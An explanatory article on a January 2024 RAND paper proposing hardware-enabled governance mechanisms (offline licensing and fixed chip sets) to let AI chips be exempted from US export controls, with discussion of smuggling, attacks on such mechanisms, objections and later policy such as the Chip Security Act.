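A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and the 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, the rule's main threshold. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the Bureau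 wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match one restricted chip.

Exporters need a licence to send chips classified under 3A090 to certain destinations. The Bureau's default is to refuse applications for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to approve most others.

The Bureau also asked the public for technical ways to keep exported chips from being combined in large numbers to train "large dual-use AI foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses. It could then exempt chips with such limits from the two classifications. It wanted designs that would be hard to circumvent, and estimates of their cost, development time and likely demand.

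The team very probably wrote the RAND paper as an answer to this question, although it is unclear whether RAND also filed it as a formal comment. The paper's subtitle, which begins "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items", follows the question's heading almost word for word and names the same two classifications. A notice reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the deadline for comments to 17 January 2024, and RAND published the paper the next day. The Future of Life Institute also replied, arguing for technical solutions in its *FLI Response to BIS*, while CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, answered a separate question about cloud computing.

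Kulp and colleagues called these built-in limits hardware-enabled governance mechanisms (HEMs). A HEM is a feature of a chip or its supporting hardware that limits or reports how the chip is used, so that a government can enforce a rule after the sale. Conventional export controls apply mostly before a chip is exported. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that this makes the controls broader than necessary, because officials have to decide who may own a chip without knowing what the owner will do with it. Kulp and colleagues examined two mechanisms, offline licensing and fixed sets.

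### Offline licensing

A chip with offline licensing works only while it holds a valid digital licence. In outline, the system has five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a public key, which lets the chip check a digital signature but not create one.
2. A licence issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a government, signs a licence that names the chip and sets a limit, such as three months of use.
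3. The owner loads the licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection for this, hence "offline".
4. The chip checks the signature and runs until the licence expires.
5. The owner asks for another licence, and the issuer checks that the owner still has the chip and is following the rules.

The limits mainly target smuggling. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* says smuggling became more attractive when the Commerce Department tightened its export controls in October 2023. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

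Paperwork alone does little to stop chip smuggling. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an exception that, at the time, let firms in many countries each import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without an export licence. A smuggler could set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars. Under offline licensing, the chips it bought would stop working when their licences expired.

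How soon smuggled chips stopped working would depend on the length of the licence. If licences last three months and a shipment disappears a week after renewal, the smuggler gets almost 12 weeks of use. Weekly licences would cut this to a few days, but a data centre with 10,000 chips would then need 520,000 licences a year instead of 40,000. Software can sign the licences, but checking chips before each renewal is harder, because a valid request doesn't prove that the chip is still in the approved building. Offline licensing therefore depends on inspections or other evidence of location, and a careless issuer would keep renewing licences for smuggled chips.

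Honest owners would depend on the issuer for as long as they used the chips. A technical fault or a slow official could stop a data centre, and a government might withhold renewals in a dispute unrelated to smuggling.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) credits the idea to Kulp and colleagues and to a team led by Aarne. Both teams had given broad overviews, so Petrie worked out the simplest version he could, which relies on firmware, the low-level software that operates a chip. He called it a "somewhat opinionated best guess" at how to introduce licensing quickly.

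### Fixed sets

In a fixed set, chips can exchange data at full speed only with the other members of a small group. In the example the Bureau gave in its question, up to 256 AI chips would form one set with ordinary processors and network cards. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a private key held in its tamperproof part. Communication with anything outside the set could not exceed 1 GB/s in at least one direction.

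This restricts large training runs because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging their results. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers of two bytes each, every exchange involves 200 gigabytes, which takes a third of a second at 600 GB/s and 200 seconds at 1 GB/s. Over 100,000 training steps, the exchanges take about nine hours at the higher speed and more than seven months at the lower. Real systems divide the work in more complicated ways, but the difference is large enough to make ordinary training across several sets impractical.

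The owner could still train smaller models within one set. If each of the 256 chips could perform 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 percent of that speed in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 31 years. A US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold for large models at 10^26 operations. With chips ten times as fast, the same run would take about three years, so the permitted size of a set would have to shrink as chips improved.

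Fixed sets do much less to limit the use of models that are already trained. A chatbot replies in text, and 1 GB/s is enough to send many millions of words a second. A buyer with a hundred sets could run a hundred or more copies of a model trained elsewhere. The Bureau's question concerned training, but the use of trained models matters too if the aim is to limit what a foreign military can do with AI.

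Better training methods could also make the 1 GB/s cap less of an obstacle. CSET noted in its comment that developers can spread a training run across data centres, and research on this aims to reduce how much data the sites must exchange.

Legitimate buyers would lose flexibility. A university that outgrew its set of chips could not simply join it to a second set, and replacing a broken chip would require an authorised way to admit the new one. Single chips would also be hard to resell. Many buyers have no need for 256 advanced chips, so they would never notice these limits, and an exemption would suit them best.

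The fixed set is closer than the licence to what the Bureau asked for, because it limits how many chips can work together. A licence mainly controls who can keep using a chip, so a licensed owner could still connect thousands of chips unless the licence included other conditions.

### Attackers and protections

According to RAND's abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Kulp and colleagues analysed the threats HEMs might face, how attackers might compromise them and how they could be protected. HEMs are hard to protect because the likely attacker owns the chip. Someone attacking a cloud has to get into a building or machines that the defender controls, whereas a buyer trying to escape an export rule has the chip in a laboratory, with as much time as it needs and perhaps a government's money and experts.

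The effectiveness of hardware limits depends largely on how much it costs to remove them from many chips. An H100-class chip costs about $25,000, according to rebuilding.tech. If an attack took $10,000 worth of skilled work per chip, unlocking 1,000 chips would cost an extra $10 million, and many smugglers would give up. A flaw in software that all the chips share is far more dangerous, because the attacker pays to find it once and can then use it on every chip. Designers can reduce that risk by giving each chip its own keys, allowing it to run only manufacturer-signed firmware, and keeping the mechanism simple enough to check thoroughly.

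Physical protection can either prevent tampering or make it visible. Making it visible is easier, but this deters an owner only if somebody inspects the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a technical report on a more ambitious kind of HEM, lists an enclosure of this type first among its future projects, so a basic part of the defence still needed development a year after the RAND paper.

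This concern with capable attackers is the clearest link between the chip paper and Winkelman's earlier research. Daniel Gonzales, the chip paper's second author, was also lead author of Cloud-Trust, the 2015 study of how well clouds withstand advanced persistent threats, and of the paper on DFORC2, the digital evidence tool. Winkelman co-wrote all three. Gonzales may have brought him into the chip project, or RAND may have wanted someone with his training in forensic computing, but RAND has not said why he joined. Winkelman's share of the chip paper is also unknown.

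### Objections

Critics quickly noticed that HEMs resemble digital rights management (DRM), the technology film and music companies use to prevent copying. The blogger struct (2024), who read the RAND and CNAS papers, called the two "conceptually very similar" in design, enforcement and implementation. In both cases, a seller tries to control a device someone else owns, and DRM has often failed to stop determined users.

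The comparison is fair, but a failure would have different consequences. Once one person removes the protection from a film, everyone can copy it, whereas removing the limit from one chip frees only that chip unless the method works cheaply on all the others. A government could therefore still benefit from a mechanism that some attackers can defeat, as long as large-scale smuggling stayed slow and expensive. It would benefit much less if it had already relaxed its export rules on the assumption that the mechanism was secure. The RAND proposal has this problem because exempted chips would already be abroad when someone discovered a flaw.

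A HEM could also create new weaknesses. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could license smuggled chips, and an attacker who could block renewals might shut down hospitals or banks that relied on the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns of security risks from remote enforcement and suggests that it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. It recommends limiting any such mechanism to a narrow set of cases, such as those where rapid enforcement is especially valuable. Offline licensing removes one route for attackers because the chip needs no permanent remote connection, but it still depends on a central key.

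The effect on privacy depends on the mechanism. A fixed set doesn't have to report anything. An offline licence requires the issuer to know who has the chip and perhaps where it is, but not what it is computing. Other HEMs would log the work a chip does, and their designers have to find ways to prove that the work is legitimate without exposing a company's data or models. Customers may still suspect that a chip with any government-approved control sends back more than its makers admit, and most can't examine the chip to find out.

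US companies could lose sales because of that suspicion. The effect depends on what the buyer could otherwise have bought. If the Bureau would have refused a licence, an exempted chip with limits is an extra sale. If every exported chip must have a HEM, customers who could already buy unrestricted US chips get a less attractive product and may look for foreign ones. CSET similarly thought that restricting cloud services could push Chinese customers towards domestic chips and help Chinese designers improve them.

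Companies that sell tracking technology expect the opposite. According to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis argued in a letter to Congress that better verification would speed up export approvals, open new markets and increase sales. The firms acknowledged that they would benefit from a tracking requirement, which may bias their forecast.

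### Developments after the paper

The idea of trading security features for easier exports spread to other groups. CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of hardware features and promise not to apply new restrictions to exported chips that had them. This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to develop HEMs. The proposal is more cautious than the RAND paper's because it would protect sales from future rules without lifting existing ones.

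Kulp later co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which looks beyond export control to the wider uses of HEMs. Location verification, for example, could give owners a cheap way to show that they still have their chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues also suggest that such features could make the United States less likely to extend its controls to more countries. Winkelman is not among the paper's ten authors, and Petrie wrote his licensing design alone. The January 2024 paper is Winkelman's only known work on AI chips.

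Engineers also proposed mechanisms that could enforce many different rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* covers ways to count total computing operations across several chips, scan work locally and update the rules after installation. Its threat models include an international treaty as well as domestic oversight. This flexibility could keep a chip from becoming obsolete when policy changes, but the owner would have to trust whoever can change the rules.

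Manufacturers are still far from being able to install these designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility study published in April 2026, found that governments could already require companies to register or report their computing power, but that licensing enforced by the hardware itself still needed research and development. It identified conventional export controls as the most fully implemented form of hardware-level enforcement, despite documented smuggling through third countries.

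The US has meanwhile tightened and then loosened those controls. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, another Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI. In January 2026 it adopted a policy that made it possible to sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip with a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main 2023 threshold. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that these sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. They saw no sign that the sales were weakening China's effort to replace US chips with its own, which undercuts the argument for selling them. The policy also gives manufacturers less reason to build a limited chip for an exemption, since a licence may let them sell an unrestricted one.

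Congress has focused on location. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its central requirement. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that audits should instead be random, because a company that knows the date can move the evidence.

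The strictest option relies on the time a signal takes to travel. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This test can show that a chip is not in Beijing, but unlike the two mechanisms in the RAND paper, it doesn't stop the chip from working or limit how many other chips it can join.

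The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account. He said Nvidia's representatives had stated in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

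In mid-November 2026, senators were considering adding the act and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. If the committee's version of the act passes, the Commerce Department will decide which mechanisms chipmakers must use, and could require only audits and no changes to the chips.
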